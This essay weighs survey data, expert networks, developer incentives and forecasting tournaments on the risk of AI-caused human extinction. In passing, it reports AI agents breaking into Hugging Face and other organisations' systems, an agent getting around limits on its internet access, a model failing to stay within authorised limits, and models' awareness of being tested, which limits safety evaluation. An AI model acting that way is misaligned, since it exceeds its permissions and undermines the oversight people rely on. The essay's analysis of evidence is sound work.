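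Some people advise laypeople to evaluate the arguments about AI extinction themselves. Philosophers who write about expertise usually advise against this. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Goldman and his successors try to judge the experts instead, because experts' training gives them a large advantage on the question itself. That is good advice about cancer drugs, but on AI extinction the experts' advantage is smaller, because nobody is trained in the whole question and much of the argument requires no technical knowledge.

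### The AI Impacts surveys

When people say what "AI researchers" think about extinction, they are usually citing AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016, it has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals.

In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues received answers from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those they contacted. They put three versions of the extinction question to different groups. The general version, quoted in full in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

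| Version of the question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome, caused by people's inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers.

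Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely to happen that way than from all causes together. Yet the researchers who answered the narrower question gave a median probability twice as high. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern when they asked forecasters about an invasion of Poland.

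In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts points out that every respondent also answered a question about "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, and that the median was at least 5% on all four questions. This is a fair defence against the charge that one strange question produced the result, but it doesn't settle whether the number is 5% or 10%.

AI Impacts conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio. After it removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. The median answer to the general question was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance, and 26%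 gave at least a 25% chance.

The median can double in a year even if few researchers change their minds, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%. If the share who say 10% or more rises from slightly under half to slightly over half, the median jumps from 5% to 10%. The mean answer to the general question rose by only about two percentage points.

Many people who repeat the result leave out that the question covered human disempowerment as well as extinction. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). A researcher who thinks there is a 2% chance of extinction and an 8% chance that people survive without any power would also have answered 10%, so nobody can tell from the survey how likely researchers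 think extinction alone is.

Other wordings make researchers seem much less worried about extinction. Portfolio reports that in a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. The two results are compatible, since a person can believe in a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something that is happening now. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Researchers were also evenly divided on how fast AI should develop over the next five years, with 34% preferring faster development and 34% preferring slower.

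Wording has its largest effect on dates. In the fourth survey, the researchers gave an even chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2098. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart. The researchers' estimates probably aren't settled if changing one word moves them by half a century, and we should assume that their probabilities of extinction are at least as unsettled.

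### Who chooses to answer

Nine out of ten people invited to the fourth survey didn't take part, and their opinions might differ from those of the people who did. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, the 51% among those who replied would correspond to 34% of all those invited. If they were half as likely, it would correspond to 68%.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues revealed little about their survey questions before people agreed to take part, to reduce the chance that opinions about extinction would affect who responded. They also checked whether some groups were more likely to respond than others. They could compare the careers of people who did and didn't respond, but not their opinions about extinction, because those who didn't respond never gave any.

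Survey results also depend on who is invited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about AI's potential, since such people are more likely to become AI researchers. AI Impacts thinks its own survey probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. Those researchers have seen the newest models, but their income also depends on those models.

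Surveys of volunteers can give very different results. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, researchers asked attendees a version of the AI Impacts question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. The main reason is probably that people who fear AI are more likely to go to an event about it. But the organisers had also added a remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded" and asked people to choose from a set of ranges instead of filling in a blank, and their survey took place more than two years after the one of AI researchers.

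Interviews with insiders have the same problem. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI, filmed 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had released 12 of the interviews when SMARTmania described them in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative. Readers can learn from the interviews why these people are afraid, but can't use them to estimate how many of their colleagues are.

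### Why a thousand opinions are not a thousand pieces of evidence

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru is usually right, so are his followers, but anyone who has heard the guru learns nothing more by asking them.

He proves the point with the likelihood ratio. Let H be the claim, X the fact that one expert believes it, and Y the fact that another does. Then

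P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The last bracket is what the second expert adds. If she would agree with the first expert just as often when he is wrong as when he is right, the bracket equals 1 and she adds nothing. This holds even if she agrees with him only 40% of the time in both cases.

A warning with a ratio of 3 would raise a listener's probability from 1% to 3%. A second, fully independent warning of the same strength would raise it to about 8%, but one that only repeated the first would leave it at 3%.

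Treating expert opinions as independent evidence gives absurd results when there are many experts. Suppose each of 1,000 experts provided independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of just 1.1, which is hardly better than no evidence. Multiplied together, these would give a ratio of more than 10^41, enough to make almost anyone certain of almost anything. No survey of opinions can provide evidence that strong, because experts read the same papers and hear the same arguments.

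There is a similar formula for numerical estimates. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,580 researchers in the fourth survey would be worth about ten independent people, and inviting a million more would not raise that number above ten. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it would be surprising if it were zero.

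An expert's agreement can count as evidence even if she heard the argument from someone else. Goldman says her agreement is new evidence if she looked for mistakes in the argument and would have rejected it had she found any. Hinton and Bengio are good examples, because they were famous for other work long before they began warning about extinction, and both changed their minds in public. Although they had heard the same arguments as everyone else, their agreement is stronger evidence than that of another person who entered the field because of those arguments.

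Hinton has said that he personally thinks the risk is above 50%, but that he usually gives a lower figure, 10% to 20%, because other experts are less worried. Averaging that lower figure with other experts' estimates therefore counts their views twice.

### Who learns from whom

The people who study extinction from AI form a fairly close community. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and traced many of its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In their account, the activities that recruit people to the community also produce much of the research that its members cite. The study is critical of the community and doesn't measure how opinions spread, but its basic description is hard to dispute.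 Hubinger, for example, worked at Yudkowsky's institute before he joined Anthropic, so their warnings are not independent.

AI safety researchers clearly form their own views of the risk. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with current methods, while Carlsmith's first estimate was 5%. They do agree that the risk is serious, but selection explains much of that agreement, since people who think the risk is negligible rarely devote their careers to it. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that AI is dangerous, much as agreement among priests is weak evidence that God exists. A survey of ordinary AI researchers is better evidence, because they didn't choose their profession based on an opinion about extinction.

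Connections between experts can distort a small poll more than a large one. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts to estimate the chance that AI causes extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. The highest estimates, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at the same university, Chalmers in Gothenburg, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. They may have reached their views separately, but it would be unwise to treat their estimates as independent without asking them.

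Skeptics are also connected to each other. Marcus wrote his doctorate under Pinker, who criticised neural networks in the 1980s, so it is not very surprising that both distrust them. Researchers who study present harms, such as biased systems, also work mostly with each other. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. An institute that studies present harms is also unlikely to hire someone who thinks those harms distract from the risk of extinction.

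LeCun's skepticism is more independent. He once worked in Hinton's laboratory but disagrees with him, and he has spent years quarrelling with Marcus. When Marcus and LeCun both reject the extinction forecast, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two friends would be. But they reject it for different reasons, and at least some of those reasons look weaker now than when they gave them.

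Goldman concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. If there were more creationists than evolutionary biologists, that would be no reason to believe in creationism. In the dispute about AI, the people within each camp are too closely connected for a count of famous names to settle it.

### Why informed people disagree

To find out what lies behind the disagreement, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements and found that their beliefs tended to fall into two groups. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool that has no goals of its own and that people can always turn off, while others saw it as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

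The disagreement was milder than those descriptions suggest. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety. 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. (Field's summary says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match his table.) Instrumental convergence is the central idea in the argument that AI could cause human extinction, so experts who don't know it can't have reached their low estimates by studying that argument and finding a flaw in it.

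But it doesn't follow that the unworried experts would worry if they studied AI safety, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Astrologers know much more about astrology than astronomers do, but an astronomer who read more about it wouldn't necessarily come to believe in it. The safety researchers in the survey were also slightly less familiar with some standard machine-learning concepts. There were probably only seven of them, since their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, and most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

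The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more direct test in 2023, which Josh Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It was an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended some of the concerned group. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls.

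Before eight weeks of discussion, the median member of the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.1%. Afterward, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The skeptics' change was equivalent to seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, whereas moving from 0.1% to 25% would have taken a ratio of 333.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators such as METR would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The two groups had fairly similar expectations for the next few years, so nothing likely to happen in that time could do much to settle the dispute.

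The skeptics and the concerned group disagreed about what would happen later. The skeptics thought that AI would take longer to far surpass people, that it would be less likely to develop lethal goals, that killing everyone would remain very hard, and that society would respond better to the danger. The median skeptic still saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery over the next thousand years, compared with 40% in the concerned group.

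These forecasts reflected a difference in outlook. The skeptics regarded extinction within a century as an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence, and pointed out that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought that building something more intelligent than people was dangerous by default, so the burden was on others to show it would be safe.

The project had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how most experts would respond to a good argument. It also took place three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. But ignorance probably doesn't explain the whole dispute, because the participants spent weeks on the same material and their estimates still differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Those estimates must have depended heavily on what each person considered normal before the project began, so a layperson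 who adopts either number is also accepting the assumptions behind it.

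## Why developers warn about their own products

Many of the people who give high estimates work for companies that sell AI, so it also matters what those companies gain when their staff talk about extinction. Evan Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO). Axios noted that commentators mostly treated the post as either a terrible communications mistake or deliberate "fear marketing". If the post was a mistake that hurt the company, he probably believed his estimate, because people rarely hurt their employer by saying something they don't believe, but he might have posted it as marketing whether or not he believed it.

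### The marketing objection

The science writer Philip Ball suggests that alarm can be a way to sell AI, because a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful (*Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball, 2026). The Los Angeles Times column against extinction fears calls this "doom-bragging" and adds that a frightening headline could distract investors from Anthropic's losses. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, thinks stories of doom help AI companies recruit "certain types of folks", according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*.

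Warnings might also lead to rules that hurt rivals. The programmer Simon Willison describes a dispute about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic denied wanting to ban them but called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers.

All these motives are plausible, and none of them requires anyone to lie. Ball himself thinks Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith. The companies also can't have invented the danger to sell their products, because Yudkowsky and others were warning about superintelligence long before those products existed.

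People who find the warnings credible draw the opposite conclusion, that developers would seldom say something so damaging about their own products unless they believed it. A drug company wouldn't normally advertise that its next pill might kill every patient. American courts sometimes accept a damaging statement that an absent witness made about himself for the same reason.

Being seen as dangerous did hurt AI companies in 2026. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). But officials were reacting to what the models could do, and might have done the same if nobody had mentioned extinction.

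The legal risk is more closely tied to the warnings. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. Every public warning makes it easier to prove that the developers acted knowingly. Anthropic has told investors that its statements about risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*).

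The warnings did not put investors off. On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had projected, and raised $81.3 billion in the largest IPO on record. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year had risen from $2.5 billion to $33.2 billion, which is enough to explain the demand, so the sale doesn't show that the warnings attracted buyers. It does show that a company growing this fast can call its technology a threat to humanity with little harm to its business, which makes such a warning weak evidence that the company believes it.

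### When an act shows what someone believes

A *costly signal* is an act that would burden someone who does not believe what it conveys. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers might value a degree even if the course taught nothing useful. If able students find the course easier than others do, they may be the only ones who think it worth finishing, and employers can then identify them by their degrees.

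Spence's students differ in what the course costs them. Developers who believe in the danger differ from those who don't mainly in what they gain by acting on it. Let c be the cost of an act and b its ordinary benefits, such as publicity and goodwill. A believer also gains v, the value she places on making a catastrophe less likely. She will act if b + v is greater than c, and a non-believer will act only if b is greater than c. The act therefore separates them when

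b < c < b + v

Suppose a pause would cost a company $1 billion and bring it goodwill worth $300 million. A company that valued the extra safety at $2 billion would pause, and one that saw no danger wouldn't. If the goodwill were worth $1.2 billion, both would pause, and outsiders couldn't tell from the pause what either believed.

Some acts are too expensive to be a fair test of whether a company is worried. If pausing cost $5 billion, neither company would do it, so the lack of a pause wouldn't show that neither was worried.

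### Warnings to investors

Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to people who might buy its shares, warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the prospectus acknowledges this concern "within our organization". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes. Reuters and other news organisations saw a leaked version of the prospectus in September, and Anthropic made it public on 26 October.

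The State of AI, a small news site, argued before the leak that Anthropic had risked little by talking about extinction for five years, and that a filing signed by its officers and directors would be different. But the law mainly deters companies from leaving a risk out. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material omission if the shares fall below the offer price.

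Hanley and Hoberg (2011), in *Litigation Risk, Strategic Disclosure and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings*, point out that investors who sue need to show both a loss and an omission, so a company can protect itself by disclosing more. They studied whether companies in 1,623 American IPOs from 1997 to 2005 revised the prospectus text after learning something important enough to change the share price. They found that strong disclosure was an effective protection against every kind of shareholder lawsuit.

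Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, judges also give some protection to optimistic forecasts that come with adequate warnings. According to the Securities Law Blog, companies can rely on this doctrine in an IPO, where the protection that Congress created for forecasts doesn't apply. The blog advises companies to warn of specific risks and avoid standard phrases. Yet a study by Cazier, McMullin and Treu (summarised by freewritings.law, 2018) found that courts and regulators were less likely to fault standard phrases. A cautious lawyer therefore has a reason to include both specific warnings and standard ones. There is no similar penalty for warning too much, because nobody loses money if a prospectus warns of human extinction and it doesn't happen.

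The length of the warnings is poor evidence too. Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words and Meta's has 15,600, but the one from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, has 50,400. Much of Anthropic's section concerns ordinary matters such as cloud contracts. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

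Fear of lawsuits may not fully explain Anthropic's warning. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June under the same rules. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has put the risk from AI as high as 20%, yet if Mills is right that Anthropic was the first to go this far, SpaceX gave no comparable warning. The comparison isn't exact, because SpaceX is also a rocket company and Anthropic had more to explain. Anthropic's own staff had discussed extinction in front of 100 million people, so leaving the subject out would have looked strange.

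The prospectus is more useful where it is specific. In it, Anthropic discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and admits that its models' awareness of being tested limits how well it can judge their safety. Outsiders can investigate claims like these, and Anthropic gains little by making them up.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The signers included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Willison later counted 1,324 signatures.

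Most employees risked very little by signing the letter, because their bosses had signed too. The request was also mild. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wanted a way to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now. He concludes that many employees are terrified. The letter is good evidence that they expect automated research to speed up, but someone could sign it as a sensible precaution without being terrified or thinking about extinction.

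Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why people who are really afraid of AI might keep building it, even though a common response to such letters is that they would stop. In a prisoner's dilemma between two companies, both would rather slow down together than race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. In terms of the inequality above, stopping alone has a high cost c and only a small safety benefit v, because the other company carries on. Failing to stop is then weak evidence that a company doesn't believe its warnings.

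The dilemma is a weaker excuse when the danger is extinction. A company that expected its own model to kill everyone would gain nothing by finishing first. Racing makes sense only if the company thinks that stopping alone would hardly reduce the danger, or that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead. Anthropic relies on the second argument. Its founders tell shareholders that they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, and they present the IPO as a step toward that goal, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. They may be right, but an AI company has a strong interest in believing this.

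### Resignations, pauses and a withdrawn pledge

Coxon gave up more. NDTV reported that he left Anthropic before his shares vested and became his, and the company went public about ten weeks later. But he had worked there for only four months and would also have lost the shares by leaving for any other job, so the loss is stronger evidence that he wanted to leave than of why he did.

A better example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and later co-wrote *AI 2027*. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI eventually let him keep them, but the loss he expected when he refused is more important, and he could have avoided it by agreeing to stay quiet.

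Companies have made sacrifices too. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to the Wall Street Journal. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also signalled that the company would not go ahead with its own IPO amid mounting safety risks.

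These decisions probably cost OpenAI a lot of money, but a company that thought extinction was impossible might have made them too. OpenAI's agents had attacked another business, a senator was investigating, and customers had reason to worry. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI was worried about controlling its current agents, but much weaker evidence that it was worried about human extinction. They also didn't last, as OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1.

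Anthropic's record is mixed. It once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that had never believed in the danger would have enjoyed the goodwill from the pledge and dropped it when it became expensive. But a company that did believe in the danger might have done the same if it thought its rivals would race ahead anyway. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that, by Anthropic's own account, safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. Some safety research needs little computing power, but 6% is a small share for a company whose head of alignment science puts the chance of extinction above 10%.

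The same month it dropped the pledge, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company is still fighting the consequences in court. The dispute shows that Anthropic will sometimes lose business for a principle it has stated in public, although this one wasn't about extinction.

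On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to ensure its systems were safe and said it "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Another promise is less credible after February than it would have been before. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggests that investors could turn against the company if a rival released a better model and Anthropic looked slow and too cautious.

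Other shareholders couldn't outvote Anthropic's founders, who control 50.1% of the vote, but money may be a bigger obstacle than votes to keeping the company's promise to pause. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A long pause would leave it paying for computers it wasn't fully using. Because this makes the promise harder to keep, keeping it would show that Anthropic believes its own warnings much more convincingly than making it does.

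Readers can compare these acts using the likelihood ratio introduced at the start. The claim here is only that the person or company sincerely believes extinction is a serious risk. The percentages are rough guesses that readers can replace with their own.

| Act | Chance if they believe it | Chance if they don't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of existential risk in a prospectus | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
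| Signing the employees' letter | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Risking a fortune to be free to criticise | 2% | 0.2% | 10 |
| Pausing training after agents break into real systems | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Dropping a pledge to pause | 50% | 70% | 0.7 |

What Kokotajlo did is the strongest evidence in the table because almost nobody would do it without believing in the danger, even though very few believers would do it either. But it is evidence about his beliefs, and much weaker evidence about those of the colleagues who signed the agreement. The ratios can't be multiplied together because they describe different people and companies.

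### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

People who suspect that these warnings are marketing often mention GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published a small version but withheld the full one, saying that people might use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, while two graduate students at Brown University built a similar model. In November OpenAI published the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

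OpenAI worried too much about GPT-2, which turned out to be fairly harmless. But it had warned of misuse, not extinction, and had said from the start that it wasn't sure holding the model back was right. Later models made convincing fake text cheap to produce. The episode is a reason to discount a developer's first estimate of how dangerous a new model is. It doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere, since a developer that was honestly unsure might also have released the model in stages.

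Anthropic made a similar decision in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's skill at hacking. Suspicion was reasonable here too, because a restricted product can seem more impressive than one anybody can buy. Anthropic has also admitted that it once underestimated how much computing power it would need, and a company short of computing power loses less by turning customers away.

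This time outsiders could check the claim within weeks. The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated network and confirmed that the model was unusually good at hacking, though the test left open whether it threatened well-defended companies. Anthropic's motives for restricting the model hardly matter when an independent test has confirmed the claim.

Checks like this depend on the companies' cooperation. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* cites a Financial Times report that the institute did not get access to a later model, Mythos 5.1, before its release. A developer that warns about a model and then denies evaluators access to it deserves less trust than one that allows them to test it.

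Evaluators can't check a claim about extinction in the same way. Anthropic's accuracy about Mythos Preview is a reason to believe its next claim about hacking, but only a slight reason to believe Hubinger's 10% estimate, because someone who judges today's models well may still misjudge what a superintelligence would do.

### Sincere people can be wrong

Even if developers mean what they say, self-interest may have shaped what they believe. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has promoted the myth of its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe it.

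Hiring could have a similar effect. If Guerrero-Saade is right about who is drawn to stories of doom, AI companies select for people who fear extinction, much as safety research does. Readers can't detect this selection from the sacrifices employees make for their beliefs, because people hired this way would make them even if their beliefs were mistaken.

A calculation shows how much the marketing objection matters once we allow for honest mistakes. Suppose insiders would believe in the danger 90% of the time if it were real and 45% of the time if it weren't. Suppose too that 80% of believers would warn the public, and that 40% of non-believers would do so for the publicity. The probability of hearing a warning from a given insider is then

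0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76 if the danger is real

0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.58 if it is not

The likelihood ratio is about 1.3. If we could prove that nobody ever warned for publicity, it would rise to 0.72/0.36, or 2. A listener who started at 1% would then end at about 2% instead of 1.3%. With these numbers, settling the argument about marketing would change her estimate by less than one percentage point, because insiders so often believe in the danger even when it isn't there. She would learn more by finding out how they came to believe in it.

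### The interests of people who dismiss the risk

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a well-known version of the marketing objection. He compared AI executives who ask for regulation to bootleggers, who profited when the United States banned alcohol. He also called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". His firm invests in AI start-ups, which strict regulation could hurt. In 2025 it helped launch a group of political committees with more than $100 million to oppose such regulation.

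An investor who expected regulation to reduce his profits would have a reason to spend this much money even if he thought the danger was real, so the spending is not good evidence that AI is safe.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so a slowdown would reduce its sales. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and three other companies also bought shares in Anthropic in a $26 billion private sale alongside the IPO. If Huang would dismiss the danger whether or not it existed, his dismissal isn't evidence either way.

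None of this shows that Andreessen or Huang is wrong, and Anthropic's share price doesn't show that Hubinger is wrong either. Having money at stake doesn't make a person's arguments better or worse. But a listener who discounts Hubinger's opinion because of the IPO should discount Andreessen's and Huang's for the same reason. She would learn more from those who spoke against their own interests, such as a chip maker that asked for a slowdown or an AI safety charity that said the danger was too small to need its work.

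## Whether accurate forecasters can be trusted on extinction

The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave the name "superforecasters" to the people who did best, year after year, in forecasting tournaments he ran with US government funding. They answered questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. Superforecasters usually have no AI model to sell, and anyone can check their records. If their skill carries over to AI, someone weighing the warnings could set aside much of the argument about credentials and motives and ask them how likely extinction is.

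But those questions mostly had answers within a year or two, and few concerned anything very unlikely. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who directs research at the Forecasting Research Institute, says that most of the evidence about good forecasting comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. The probability that AI causes extinction may be far below that range.

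### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, Karger, Tetlock and their colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. About 30 of the experts worked on AI, and the others worked on dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics.

Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams, and later merged these into mixed teams. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words.

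The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions with answers by 2030, but not on extinction by 2100. For later dates they used *reciprocal scoring*, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock 2022) recommends for questions that are hard to score in the usual way. Participants predicted other participants' answers, and scored better the closer they came. The idea is that if hard work brings people nearer to the truth, the best way to predict a hard-working stranger's answer is to work out the right one. The organisers also gave cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful.

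Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
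| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction, which is slightly broader than the death of every human. The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. They put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in 5,000, while the superforecasters put it at one in a million. Both 2030 figures are hard to reconcile with the fear Coxon reported among his colleagues that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. However, participants made these forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out.

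People within each group also disagreed with one another. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

The superforecasters gave lower odds of extinction than the AI experts mainly because the groups disagreed about what would happen once advanced AI exists, rather than about whether AI would stall before then. Among the participants who later answered a follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median in the tournament had been 0.225% and the AI experts' 2%, a ratio of about nine. The survey asked them to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters'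 median rose to 1% and the experts' to 6%, which was still six times as high.

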